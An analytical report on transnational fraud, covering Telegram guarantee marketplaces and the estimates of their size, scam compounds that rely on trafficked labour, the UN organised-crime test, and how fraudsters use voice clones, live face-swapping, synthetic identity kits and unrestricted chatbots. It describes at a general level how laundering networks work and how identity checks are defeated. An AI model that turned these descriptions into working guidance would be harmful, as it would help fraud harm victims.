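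Interpol describes a 2023 case in which a Massachusetts workers' union lost USD 6.4 million. Criminals imitated its investment manager's email and had a payment redirected to their own account. The money went through several intermediary bank accounts, and the launderers tried to send it on to banks and cryptocurrency exchanges in China, Singapore and Nigeria. Investigators traced proceeds to seven American accounts. Laundering money this way takes people and accounts in several places, which a fraudster who has only rented an email template will not have.

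Chinese-language networks have an advantage in this business because China limits how much money people may take out of the country. In underground banking, a launderer with stolen dollars abroad can give them to a customer who pays the equivalent in renminbi inside China, so no bank has to send money across the border. Recorded Future notes that USDT also helps criminals get around these controls. UNODC has identified casinos and cryptocurrency as major drivers of underground banking in Southeast Asia, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*.

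Telegram has used the same demand to defend guarantee marketplaces. When asked why it had not closed Xinbi's new channels, it replied that they gave Chinese users a way around capital controls. Robinson rejects this in his article for RUSI, saying that Xinbi exists almost entirely to support online scams. But he also says the laundering networks behind the marketplaces handle North Korean cryptocurrency thefts and Russian sanctions evasion, so their customers are not all fraudsters.

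### From Eastern Europe to South Asia

Interpol gives the example of a cross-border supply chain that runs from sellers of phishing kits in Eastern Europe through scam centres in Southeast Asia to launderers in South Asia. It attributes this only to "information" and gives no case, date or amount.

Each link is plausible because the maker of a kit can sell it anywhere without speaking to a victim, the scam centre has the workers to contact many people, and the launderer has the accounts. Interpol also reports that criminals in Eastern Europe work with criminals in East and Southeast Asia, and it names South Asia among the regions through which launderers move the proceeds of investment fraud.

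It is less clear what the scam centres do with the kits. They mostly run investment and romance frauds, in which victims send the money willingly, so they have less obvious use for a page that steals passwords. Such a page would be more useful for impersonation fraud, which some centres also commit, or for collecting personal data.

The scam centre's managers may arrange each purchase in this example separately. Interpol gives the example directly after describing the full-service hubs, which could suggest that all three parties meet in one marketplace, but that seems unlikely if the hubs are Chinese-language. A seller in Eastern Europe would more naturally use a Russian- or English-language shop, or their own Telegram channel.

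Launderers also use other routes. Interpol found that money stolen in Europe usually passes through accounts in the continent's southwest and southeast before it reaches financial centres in East Asia and the Middle East. The route probably depends more on where the victim banks than on where the fraud kit came from.

### What the billions count

Every USDT payment appears on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows wallet addresses but not names. Analysts work out which wallets belong to a marketplace or its vendors and add up the payments. Their totals depend on how many wallets they have identified and which payments they include. DL News' *Chainalysis reports on Southeast Asia's $49bn crypto crime marketplace* covers the highest estimate for Huione. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026), published by The Record, reports one of the estimates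 for Xinbi, from Elliptic.

| Marketplace | Estimate in USD | When published | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huione | 49 billion | Mid-2024 | Money processed since 2021, according to Chainalysis | DL News |
| Huione | At least 24 billion | April 2025 | Payments into the wallets of the marketplace and its vendors over four years, according to UNODC | FullyCrypto |
| Huione | At least 31 billion | 2026 | Transactions through the marketplace | RUSI |
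| Tudou | 14.6 billion | 2026 | Transactions until it closed | RUSI |
| Xinbi | 21 billion | Mid-2026 | Transactions to date | RUSI |
| Xinbi | At least 24 billion | September 2026 | Transactions since 2022, according to Elliptic | Reddick |
| Xinbi | 17 billion | September 2026 | Inflows | TRM Labs |
| Xinbi | More than 36 billion | September 2026 | All money processed since about 2022, including ordinary currency | TRM Labs |

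The two figures from TRM Labs show how much the estimate depends on the method. The larger is about twice the smaller, roughly as expected if it counted money both coming in and going out. It also includes ordinary currency, so double counting may not fully explain the difference.

Estimates can change a lot as analysts find more wallets. Chainalysis first estimated that illicit cryptocurrency addresses received USD 24.2 billion in 2023. A year later, in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), it raised the figure to USD 46.1 billion, partly because it had identified more wallets belonging to groups such as Huione's vendors.

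None of the totals in the table separates tool sales from laundering, but laundering probably accounts for most of the money. The totals include the full sum a vendor launders, even though the vendor keeps only a commission, while the sale of a phishing kit adds only the kit's price. Fox Business' *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans* (2026) reports that the US Secret Service traced money through Xinbi's network after a Virginia resident reported losing USD 800,000. If that whole sum reached wallets included in the count, it would add as much to the total as 4,000 monthly subscriptions to the phishing kit Outsider, at USD 200 each.

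RUSI compares Huione's USD 31 billion with USD 216 million for Silk Road and about USD 1 billion for AlphaBay, two large dark-web markets. Huione was far bigger, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because Huione's total includes stolen money that was only passing through, while the other two totals are mostly payments for goods such as drugs.

The totals are therefore better evidence about the laundering market than about how many people rent fraud tools. User counts don't measure the number of renters either. UNODC reported more than 970,000 users for Huione, and TRM Labs counted 657,643 subscribers to Xinbi's Telegram channels in September 2026, but a subscriber may never buy anything, and one person can hold several accounts. Tajin Group's operators alone had bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames.

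### The marketplaces in late 2026

Xinbi became the largest of the three after Huione closed in May 2025 and Tudou closed in January 2026. Many of Huione's vendors first moved to Tudou, in which Huione owned a 30 per cent stake, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. Vendors can move quickly because they keep their own stock, contacts and skills, and a new operator mainly has to provide the guarantee.

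Guarantee marketplaces have depended on Telegram for channels and Tether for currency. Xinbi began to reduce this dependence around June 2025. It encouraged vendors and launderers to use SafeW, an encrypted messaging app, and introduced XinbiPay, a wallet that does not check users' identities. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* reports that payments through its older Telegram wallet fell in December 2025, while activity on the new systems rose sharply in January. The change brought Xinbi closer to what Interpol describes, where communications and payments are in the same place as the goods.

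Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors at the start of September 2026, according to a count by the security company DarkTower, cited by Reddick. By 9 September, when the United States imposed sanctions, Xinbi's main Telegram channel was no longer available and Tether had frozen some of Xinbi's funds. Xinbi's administrators told users they would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize, and Robinson expected them to try to rebuild.

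Xinbi's vendors can move to other marketplaces. Elliptic tracks about 30 Chinese-language markets on Telegram, according to BeInCrypto. The Dabai marketplace was active when Recorded Future studied it earlier in 2026. It has never had a website, probably because Huione's website made Huione easier for police and researchers to track.

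## Why does Interpol treat fraud as transnational organised crime?

Interpol urges police to treat fraud as "a networked, transnational threat rather than a series of isolated incidents". It takes this view even though the maker of a phishing kit, the scam centre operators who buy it and the launderer who moves the proceeds may know each other only by username.

Interpol treats fraud this way partly because its job is to help police in different countries work together. A local force that can investigate a fraud from start to finish has little need of Interpol. The way Interpol scores crimes also tends to give organised groups higher scores. A thousand unconnected beginners might do as much damage as one syndicate, but none of them would score highly on capability or reach.

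Governments have also moved towards treating fraud as transnational organised crime. According to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*, an executive order President Trump signed on 6 March 2026 describes cybercrime as an attack on Americans by transnational criminal organisations. At the Vienna summit later that month, the British minister Lord Hanson called fraud "one of the defining security issues of our age". The label can also have legal consequences, because a United Nations convention provides for extradition, joint investigations and mutual legal assistance in cases of transnational organised crime.

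### The legal test

The United Nations (2000) adopted the Convention against Transnational Organized Crime in November 2000, and it came into force in 2003. Nearly every country has joined it, according to UNODC's *Defining organized crime* (2018). The negotiators defined an organised criminal group rather than organised crime itself, because the features of organised crime vary from case to case and change over time. Such a group has at least three members, exists for a period of time and acts together to commit one or more serious crimes for financial or other material benefit. A serious crime is one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, so national law determines whether a particular fraud counts.

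The group must also be "structured", which only means that it did not form at random to commit an offence on the spot. Members need no formal roles or hierarchy, and the membership can change.

An offence is transnational if any one of these conditions applies:

- The offenders commit it in more than one country.
- They commit it in one country, but do a substantial part of the preparation, planning, direction or control in another.
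- They commit it in one country, but it involves an organised criminal group that is active in several.
- They commit it in one country, but it has substantial effects in another.

Online fraud often passes this part of the test. Someone who steals a large sum from a victim abroad probably meets the last condition even if they never travel.

Deciding who belongs to a group is harder. A scam centre is clearly a group, but a person who works alone with a rented phishing kit does not join one just by paying a subscription. Thousands of customers who have never met do not obviously act together either.

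The supplier may still be liable. The convention requires countries to criminalise agreeing with at least one other person to commit a serious crime for gain, knowingly taking part in a group's criminal activities, or both. Taking part includes aiding a serious crime that involves the group. Prosecutors could therefore charge a supplier who knows that a scam centre will use a kit for fraud, and a court may infer that knowledge from the circumstances.

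Interpol does not cite the convention or define organised crime in its assessment. The fraud networks it describes range from individual offenders to transnational syndicates.

### The offender profile

Interpol's profile of fraud offenders covers 14 attributes. Interpol rated offenders as skilled, adaptable and highly organised, and found that they use forged documents, false identities and legal companies. It rated their financial and material resources, their use of violence and the collaboration between groups as moderate.

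In the key findings, Interpol describes criminal networks as "cooperating globally", but its rating for collaboration is lower than that description suggests. Both may be accurate, since a group can buy a kit from abroad without planning anything with the seller. But the profile contains little evidence of a single worldwide network. In all five regions, most of the offenders police sought through fraud-related Notices and Diffusions were nationals of countries in the same region.

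Interpol takes the moderate rating for violence as a sign that police need to learn more about the suffering fraud causes. The rating could also result from combining scam centres, where violence is routine, with fraudsters who never meet their victims. Interpol does not break the profile down by region or type of fraud, so it is impossible to tell.

### How a scam centre works

Scam centres are Interpol's strongest evidence that fraud can be organised crime. Interpol's *Crime Trend Update* (2025) describes two sets of victims. Traffickers lure the first with false job offers, detain them in compounds and force them to defraud the second, who are often in other countries.

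By late 2025, people of nearly 80 nationalities had fallen victim to this kind of trafficking, up from 66 early that year, according to an Interpol assessment. A chart in the assessment puts the number above 80. Both figures indicate how widely the traffickers recruit, but not how many people they hold.

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers in scam compounds, most of whom had been deceived about the work or the conditions. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) gives the same number as an upper figure for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors and used accounts from several dozen others. These accounts are good evidence of what happens in the compounds, but a small sample for judging how common each abuse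 is.

Some survivors told OHCHR that officials had guided them through immigration on arrival. The operators usually took victims' passports before showing them a contract. One man from Bangladesh had to sign up for 18 months and promise to make USD 200,000 in profit. A Thai victim had a target of USD 9,500 a day. People worked 16 hours a day or more, and managers punished missed targets with fines, beatings, submersion in water or sale to another compound. Some families received ransom demands, reportedly as high as USD 100,000.

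The work is highly organised. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders, including 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors. In romance baiting, junior workers send the opening messages and find out the target's age, job, family background and investment experience. The team drops people who seem poor or suspicious. The workers then build a relationship with the rest, usually over weeks or months, but *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026) describes a man trafficked to a centre in Myanmar who had only four days for each victim.

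Once the victim trusts the worker, senior staff take over the conversation. They persuade the victim to invest, make the fake platform show profits and invent fees when the victim tries to withdraw money. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87 per cent of the staff did the messaging. The other 13 per cent handled the investments, management, laundering and technology.

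Large compounds also need protection. Survivors told OHCHR that they had seen police enter compounds and often take payments from managers, and that operators knew about raids in advance. OHCHR quotes UNODC's conclusion that "large-scale scam centre operations could not exist without some official complicity". A rented phishing kit does not provide this protection, the buildings or the guards.

### Other ways to organise fraud

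Interpol also describes groups that work quite differently from these compounds. The last column of the table applies the convention's test to its descriptions.

| Model | Who deceives the victims | How the work is organised | Transnational organised crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds in Southeast Asia | Mostly workers whom traffickers deceived | Large guarded sites with managers, quotas and local protection | Yes |
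| Sales offices in Europe | Sales staff, rarely trafficked | "Boiler rooms" that use high-pressure selling by phone or online | Yes, if the victims or managers are abroad |
| Pyramid schemes in West and Central Africa | Recruits forced to draw in family and friends | Local networks that use messaging apps and mobile money | Organised, but not always transnational |
| Affiliate networks run from Central Asia | Local partners | Local partners do the daily work, while the central group controls technology, money and command | Yes, if the partners or victims are abroad |

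Police have found scam offices in central, eastern and southern Europe, including the Western Balkans. These offices mainly sell fake investments. They show that criminals can run investment fraud without forced labour, presumably by paying the staff.

The African networks make money by charging new recruits fees and pressing them to sell overpriced or fake products. Interpol says the networks appear to be local and recruit locally or regionally. If the organisers, recruits and victims are all in one country, the scheme may be organised crime and trafficking without being transnational.

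The Central Asian model comes closest to fraud-as-a-service, because one group supplies the technology and another does the daily work. But the central group also supplies the money and gives the orders, whereas someone who rents a phishing kit decides how to use it. Interpol mentions no specific case, so it is hard to know how much skill the local partners need.

Interpol says the scam-centre model spread from Southeast Asia to the rest of the world. But Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue*, published in August 2026, warns that describing recent cases as the start of an expansion beyond Southeast Asia could oversimplify how these groups developed. It maps Chinese-speaking scam syndicates in 45 countries since 2010.

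The new scam centres don't all belong to the same networks. In The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Interpol analyst Stephanie Baroud said that some centres in the Americas, Africa and the Middle East have Asian elements that suggest links to Southeast Asian gangs, while local or regional groups run others.

### Links to drugs and terrorism

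Interpol's case for polycriminality is strongest for human trafficking, because the operators of a compound commit both crimes at once when they hold people by force and make them defraud others. Interpol found that criminals in the Middle East and North Africa charged Syrian refugees up to USD 5,000 for supposed safe passage to Europe, brought them to Cyprus or Italy, then forced them to work or abandoned them.

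The evidence linking fraud to drug trafficking is thinner. Interpol cites the arrest of a suspect with alleged links to Tren de Aragua, a gang that originated in Venezuela, in connection with a USD 150 million cryptocurrency fraud. The scheme laundered money from drug trafficking and extortion in South America and the Iberian Peninsula. This case connects one fraud to drug money, but it doesn't show how often drug gangs take up fraud. Interpol's *Crime Trend Update* also reports that traffickers can use the same routes for scam-centre workers, drugs, firearms and protected wildlife. Interpol expects criminals to diversify as a result, but separate groups can use the same route.

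Interpol's evidence linking fraud to terrorism comes mainly from Operation Catalyst, which it ran with the African Union's police body, Afripol, in six African countries between July and September 2025. Investigators examined a cryptocurrency Ponzi scheme that posed as an online trading platform and paid earlier investors with money from later ones. More than 100,000 people in at least 17 countries lost an estimated USD 562 million.

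According to Interpol's *83 arrests in landmark African operation against terrorism financing* (2025), several high-value wallets were "potentially linked" to terrorist financing. The investigation was still under way when Interpol published this in October 2025. The USD 562 million is the victims' total loss, so it doesn't show how much terrorists received, if anything. Across all its cases, the operation found only about USD 260 million potentially linked to terrorism, and police had seized about USD 600,000 of that.

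The operation produced more direct evidence on a smaller scale. Police in Kenya arrested two people for recruiting young people into terrorist groups online, and traced the money behind the recruitment through a cryptocurrency platform to people in Tanzania. Interpol does not say that this money came from fraud. Of the 83 people arrested in the operation, 21 were held for terrorism-related crimes, 28 for financial fraud and money laundering, 16 for online scams and 18 for illegal use of virtual assets. Interpol does not say how many were suspected of both fraud and terrorism.

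In its 2026 assessment, Interpol repeats the cautious wording about the wallets when it describes the case, but its key findings section says more definitely that terrorist groups in Africa "have been found to rely on fraud schemes" to raise money. The Wilson Center then reported this as a finding about terrorist groups in general. Interpol may have intelligence that supports the stronger wording, but the case it describes doesn't support it.

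### Fraud that is local or loosely organised

Other researchers have found many fraudsters who are not part of a transnational syndicate. The University of Portsmouth's *From demons to mega behemoths* (2026) summarises a study of 97 fraudsters from Nigeria, Ghana and India. Some worked alone, and others in small groups, often formed among friends or couples. Larger groups had specialised roles, and the largest ran call centres with 10 to 200 people. A fraudster working alone or with one partner does not meet the convention's minimum of three people, even if every victim is abroad. The 97 were not a random sample, so the study can't show what share of fraudsters work this way.

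The Police Foundation's *Serious fraud offending in the UK* describes the impact of serious fraudsters as "strikingly local". Most of them targeted people in the UK, sometimes in regions close to where they lived, even in cases linked to cybercriminals. The foundation's research report, *Understanding the characteristics of serious fraud offending in the UK* (2023), is an exploratory, qualitative study of offences committed in the UK. British investigators may also find it easier to identify offenders who live in the UK, and Interpol is more likely to hear about those who cross borders.

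Fraud can become transnational without a syndicate directing it from abroad. *The evolution of Nigerian cybercrime* examines two Nigerian networks based in Europe that committed online fraud but did much of their work offline. Their members were mobile, and the study suggests that such networks can spread when people migrate and form new local groups. Police would need to cooperate across borders, but arresting a leader in one country might not stop groups elsewhere.

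### Skilled groups and low barriers

Interpol's description of fraudsters as skilled and highly organised is in tension with its claim that services and AI let people with little skill run professional frauds. Interpol also says that barriers to entry are low, but in the offender profile this refers only to start-up costs, and a fraud can be cheap to start and still require skill.

As with the fake-sale network Classiscam, the suppliers and organisers may have the skill, while the customers and workers need little. Evidence from scam centres gives this some support. Gressel and colleagues found that managers could train workers quickly, even those with no experience, gave them scripts to copy and paste, and left the most difficult persuasion to senior staff. Managers could also buy the fake investment site instead of building it. One trafficking victim from China had heard that a copy with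 the source code cost a little over USD 200 on the shopping site Taobao.

The South American group in Interpol's profile divided its work similarly. A technician forged the fingerprints, recruiters identified and impersonated the victims, and storekeepers turned the stolen credit into money by putting purchases through their shops. The storekeepers probably needed no technical knowledge, but the group did need people who owned shops.

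But the scam-centre workers may be more capable than this explanation implies. The head of the UN migration agency said that traffickers recruit people who often speak English very well and have degrees, according to Associated Press' *UN Warns of Growing Trafficking Pipeline to Online Scam Centers* (2026). Fluent English helps in deceiving people abroad, even with a script. A Malaysian survivor told Gressel and colleagues that training covered personality types and how to give the target "emotional value". These workers needed social skills, even if they may have needed little technical skill.

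The traffickers' advertisements could also explain the number of graduates. The Straits Times reports that many of the fake jobs promise good pay to educated English speakers, so those are the people who apply. The operators may want workers with these skills, or they may find that such offers attract people willing to travel.

A more serious problem is that forced workers do not set up the fraud. Whoever opens a compound needs premises, traffickers, money launderers and protection from officials, which depend more on money and contacts than on programming skills. Scam centres are therefore better evidence that organisers can split fraud into tasks simple enough for people with no criminal experience than that such people could easily start a scam of their own.

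The phishing service LabHost is a closer example of what Interpol means by low barriers, because its customers chose to commit fraud and rented the tools. The two kinds of evidence concern different people, but Interpol uses "fraud" for both.

### Is automation replacing forced labour?

If most of the work in a compound is sending scripted messages, the operators have an obvious reason to give it to a language model. Fortune (2025) reported that some centres already used AI to write and send their opening messages. Ling Li, a co-author of Gressel's who has studied the compounds, told the magazine that language models might eventually take over the later steps too.

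So far, AI seems to have helped workers more than it has replaced them. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. Some compounds were testing systems that let one worker conduct several conversations at once, but none of the insiders reported a centre that had fully automated the relationship-building stage. They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for direct access to the models, though this may have changed since the interviews.

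Reports from 2026 mostly agree that the compounds still rely on people. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) describes workers using deepfakes, machine translation and mass messaging to become more effective. In the Bloomberg story that The Star carried in February, Interpol's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, said he had not seen AI reduce trafficking into Southeast Asia. He expected the number of "worker bees" to fall over time, but thought the operators would still need recruiters, coordinators, engineers and people to handle the money.

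In July, the UN migration agency reported a sharp rise in trafficking into the centres, according to The Straits Times. Crackdowns may explain part of the increase, because they free people whom aid agencies can then count. The figures could also rise even if each fraud needs fewer workers, as long as the number of frauds grows fast enough. Still, a sharp rise would be hard to reconcile with large-scale replacement of forced labour.

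The operators also make money from the workers themselves by charging them for food, medicine and supposed debts, demanding ransoms from their families and selling them to other compounds. Chatbots can't replace this income, so forced labour may stay profitable for longer than a simple comparison of wages and software costs would suggest.

AI can also help traffickers find more workers. OHCHR reports evidence that criminals use it to search social media for people with money or employment problems, whom they then target with false job offers. According to Baroud, quoted in the same Bloomberg story in The Star, mistakes used to expose many fake job advertisements, but criminals can now produce realistic ones within seconds.

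Deepfakes have also created new jobs in the compounds. According to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the magazine WIRED, operators advertise for people to appear in video calls with their faces disguised by AI. The advertised jobs involve around a hundred calls a day.

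## What do generative AI tools add?

A scam centre making deepfake video calls still needs a person in front of the camera, because the software changes only the face. The other AI products Interpol describes also do part of a job that a person used to do. A cloned voice replaces an impressionist, and a language model can replace a translator, a copywriter or the worker who types the replies.

Many of the published prices come from Group-IB, a security company that monitors criminal forums and Telegram channels. The table draws on its 2026 white paper, *Weaponized AI*. The prices are what sellers asked for, and they don't show how well a product worked or how many people bought it.

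| Product | Who did the work before | Asking price in USD |
|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning service | An impressionist | Under 10 a month |
| Made-to-order deepfake photo or video | An actor or a video editor | 10 to 50 |
| Live face-swapping software | An actor who resembled the person | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Voice system for scam calls | Callers and their supervisors | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Synthetic identity kit | A forger | 5 to 15 |
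| Unrestricted chatbot | A copywriter, translator or typist | 30 to 200 a month |
| Bulk email software with AI | A copywriter and a translator | 50 to 1,000 |

### The ten-second voice clone

Voice-cloning software learns how voices differ from recordings of many speakers. It then needs only a short sample of a person's speech to read any text aloud in a similar voice. A related technique, voice conversion, changes a caller's speech into that person's voice.

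Ordinary companies also sell voice cloning. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the recording for USD 150, using a service that offered cloning from USD 5 a month.

Interpol writes in its 2026 assessment that attackers need just 10 seconds of audio to make a highly convincing voice clone, which they can use to impersonate people accurately and get past authentication systems. It cites a press release of 20 January 2026, in which Group-IB writes that attackers collect as little as 10 seconds of audio from social media, webinars or old phone calls to make "convincing clones". Group-IB describes no test of this, names no software and doesn't say who found the clones convincing.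 It also doesn't mention authentication systems in that sentence.

The white paper repeats the figure, again without a test to support it. Group-IB does mention an experiment with the broadcaster Channel News Asia, which cloned a journalist's voice on a public platform, but gives no sample length or measure of success.

Group-IB sells threat intelligence, fraud protection, digital forensics and help after cyberattacks, so it gains if companies worry about deepfakes. It also works with Interpol, and its press release quotes a former Interpol director of cybercrime. But its work gives it access to criminal channels that few outsiders see, and the ten-second figure may well be right. Barrington and her co-authors cloned 220 people's voices from two recordings each. The clips in their study averaged about five seconds, so the two recordings may have totaled little more than ten seconds.

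### Can people tell the difference?

Barrington and colleagues tested their voice clones on 604 listeners. They played pairs of clips to 304 of them and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the listeners said the speaker was the same about 80 per cent of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11 per cent of pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so the listeners weren't simply agreeing with everything. The other 300 listeners heard single clips and judged which were AI-generated.

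The test with pairs comes closer to a phone scam, since someone who answers a call normally wonders who is speaking, not whether the voice is artificial. But the listeners didn't know the speakers. A mother might notice a flaw in a clone of her daughter's voice that a stranger would miss, or be too frightened to notice it.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) made their clones from about four minutes of speech per person. They removed breaths and background noise from both the real and the cloned recordings, which took away some possible clues. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) collected 35,532 judgements through an online game. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts for bank, tax and prize scams, but with generic AI voices instead of clones of real people. *Fooling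 the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) used video clips from two research collections that are older than current video tools.

| Study | Participants | What they judged | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Real voices and clones of 220 speakers | 61% of clones, 67% of real voices |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | 40 clones and 40 real voices | 42% of clones, 62% of real voices |
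| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Real voices and voices from 138 AI systems | 71% of AI voices, 64% of real voices |
| Bhatti and colleagues | 22 | 8 AI and 8 human recordings of scam scripts | 37.5% overall |
| Hashmi and colleagues | 110 | 40 videos from each collection, half of them fake | 63% and 60% overall at first viewing |

Lavan's listeners judged the clones human almost as often as the real voices, and the small difference could easily be chance. Another 50 people heard invented AI voices instead of clones and judged only 41 per cent of them human, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A copy of a real person's voice therefore seems more convincing than a voice the software makes up.

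Müller and Choong compared their results with those of a similar game from 2021. On average, players recognised fakes about as often as before, but their accuracy on real voices fell from 73 to 64 per cent, so people seem to have become more suspicious of recordings in general. Detection rates for fakes also varied widely between tools. Players caught only 61 per cent of the voices from commercial services, which are among the easiest for a fraudster to obtain. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.

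The players chose to take part and were mostly young. The comparison by age showed no clear trend, but it covered only people from 18 to 49. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that older players were easier to fool in the earlier game. The new results are therefore a poor guide to how pensioners would do.

Bhatti's 22 participants did worse than chance, but they are too few for a firm conclusion. Many relied on pauses and filler words, but the researchers had written the same ones into both the AI and human versions.

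In Hashmi's experiment, people overestimated their own accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Although they learned the right answer after each video, they got only 68 per cent right when they watched the same videos again. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, showed 271 people silent five-second clips that included newer kinds of fake, and reported that participants did poorly on the best fakes.

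The participants knew they were looking or listening for fakes, except in Barrington's test with pairs. A victim gets no warning, so is probably easier to deceive, but can ask questions. Barrington's listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, and the researchers suggest drawing a suspicious caller into a longer conversation. None of these experiments measured whether anyone would have sent money.

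### Live face swapping

Face-swapping software tracks the expressions and head movements of the person on camera and draws another face over theirs in every frame, so the other caller sees what looks like an ordinary video call.

Group-IB tracks several groups that sell such software, mostly to large scam operations. One of them, Haotian AI, had more than 11,000 subscribers on its Telegram channel, and a similar Chinese-speaking seller, Chenxin AI, had more than 4,000. As with the guarantee marketplaces, these counts may include people who never buy anything. Haotian AI's price depends on how much support the customer wants. In a separate blog post, Group-IB calls live deepfakes an emerging "niche" and says the sellers mainly supply fraud networks in Southeast Asia.

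Live face-swapping does work outside the advertisements. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) recorded 72 live sessions with six volunteers, using two face-swapping programs on a single computer with one graphics card. Each volunteer was given a face of the same gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either most reliably spoils the effect. The need for a match may be one reason scam centres advertise for "AI models" instead of using whichever worker is free.

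The best-known deepfake video meeting took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. According to the police account summarised in *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026), a message drew an employee into a supposedly confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, and the employee then made large transfers to several accounts. Group-IB puts the loss at USD 25 million and says the employee had doubted the message until the familiar faces and voices appeared.

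Group-IB uses this case as an example of a live deepfake. But according to Ferrara, the criminals assembled the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings, and followed it with further instructions. This account fits prerecorded footage at least as well as live face swapping. The case shows that a fake meeting can persuade an employee to pay, but not that the criminals used a product like Haotian AI's. Group-IB's white paper also gives two versions of what is apparently the same case. In one, a finance worker believed a fake chief financial officer, and in the other, the chief financial officer believed a fake chief executive.

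The public evidence for live face swapping inside scam centres comes mostly from sellers' channels, job advertisements and reports of workers using deepfakes. This evidence makes it very likely that scam centres use live face swapping, but it doesn't show how often the technique determined whether a victim paid.

### Synthetic identity kits

Banks and lenders that accept customers online must verify their identity, a duty known as "know your customer". The applicant usually photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or short video, and software compares the two faces. Fraudsters can submit a forged document with a matching AI-generated face, and some use software that replaces the phone's camera feed with a deepfake.

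Interpol reports that criminals sell "synthetic identity kits" with AI-generated video avatars, cloned voices and biometric data at affordable prices. This closely follows Group-IB's press release, which gives a price of USD 5. But in the white paper's price list, the product that costs USD 5 to 15 is a set of photos and documents. Face-swapping software and voice systems are listed separately and cost far more, so the USD 5 price probably doesn't include a video avatar or cloned voice.

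Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Supercharges Attacks in Cybercrime's New 'Fifth Wave'* used the USD 5 figure in a heading about "deepfake kits". Biometric Update listed separate prices for the identities, the made-to-order images and the face-swapping software, and wrote that the cheaper products give "even unskilled criminals" ways around identity checks. Both articles drew on Group-IB, so they add little independent evidence.

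Group-IB documents a case in which it helped one financial institution identify 8,065 attempts to get loans with AI-generated photos, along with 5,702 fraudulent accounts. It dates the attempts to January to August 2025, but its count includes 1,618 from the last four months of 2024, so the period was probably a full year. Group-IB interprets the 80 per cent share of attempts made in 2025 as a sign of growing interest. Since the 2025 period was twice as long, the monthly rate roughly doubled.

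The company also identified 88 devices. If these accounted for all the attempts, they averaged more than 90 each, which looks more like the work of a few frequent operators than of many beginners. Group-IB counted attempts and accounts, not loans paid out, and the fakes were static images. The number of new devices fell sharply after Group-IB introduced new detection methods in November 2024.

The market for these services also seems smaller than the press release suggests. Group-IB found a little over 300 relevant forum posts from 2022 to September 2025. It counted 50 usernames offering deepfake services in 2024 and 53 by September 2025. The 52 per cent increase it announced for 2025 depends on an estimate that the number would reach 76 by the end of the year.

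Interpol is especially concerned about synthetic identities based on children's data, which combine a real child's details with a false face and papers that a kit can supply. Parents post their children's photos and personal details online, and the theft often goes undetected until the child grows up.

### Messages, websites and grooming chatbots

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to follow an instruction. A fraudster can tell it which company to imitate and in what language, and get a fluent message without hiring a translator or copywriter. It can also write the code for a web page, which saves a designer's work, as with the phishing services Darcula and Outsider.

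Interpol reports that fraudsters are using AI to write highly personalised emails for business email compromise in Asia and the Pacific. It also describes fake investment sites with AI-generated dashboards, and sales pitches in the victim's own language that appeal to religion, ethnicity or nationality. It gives no figures for how common these methods are.

Police have shut down at least one seller that combined phishing kits with AI. Spain's Guardia Civil dismantled the Spanish-speaking GXC Team, which Group-IB first noticed in 2023, in October 2025. The group charged USD 150 to 900 for kits that imitated more than 36 banks, government agencies and other organisations, and Group-IB found at least 250 of its phishing domains. For USD 500 a month, customers also got Android malware that intercepted one-time codes. Group-IB praises the group's "innovative use of AI-powered phishing" but doesn't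 explain what the AI did, and it considers the tools technically unremarkable. The malware may have mattered more to customers than the AI.

SpamGPT's seller promotes it as an autonomous agent that can run a whole email campaign, but the interface Group-IB shows is from a testing environment. Group-IB knows of at least three bulk email tools with AI, and finds that criminals mostly use AI to personalise messages and get them past spam filters.

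A grooming chatbot takes a description of an invented person and the conversation so far, then writes the next reply. It replaces the worker who types the messages and, if the victim speaks another language, a translator. Some models can hold whole conversations, but the best-documented use in scam centres is workers drafting and translating their messages with ChatGPT.

AI can also help a human caller. In June 2025 Group-IB uncovered a scam call centre whose software transcribed conversations live and suggested replies to the caller, as a supervisor listening in might. The operators were English speakers who mainly targeted users of cryptocurrency exchanges. Group-IB writes that such centres still rely on people for "critical stages".

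### "Dark" language models

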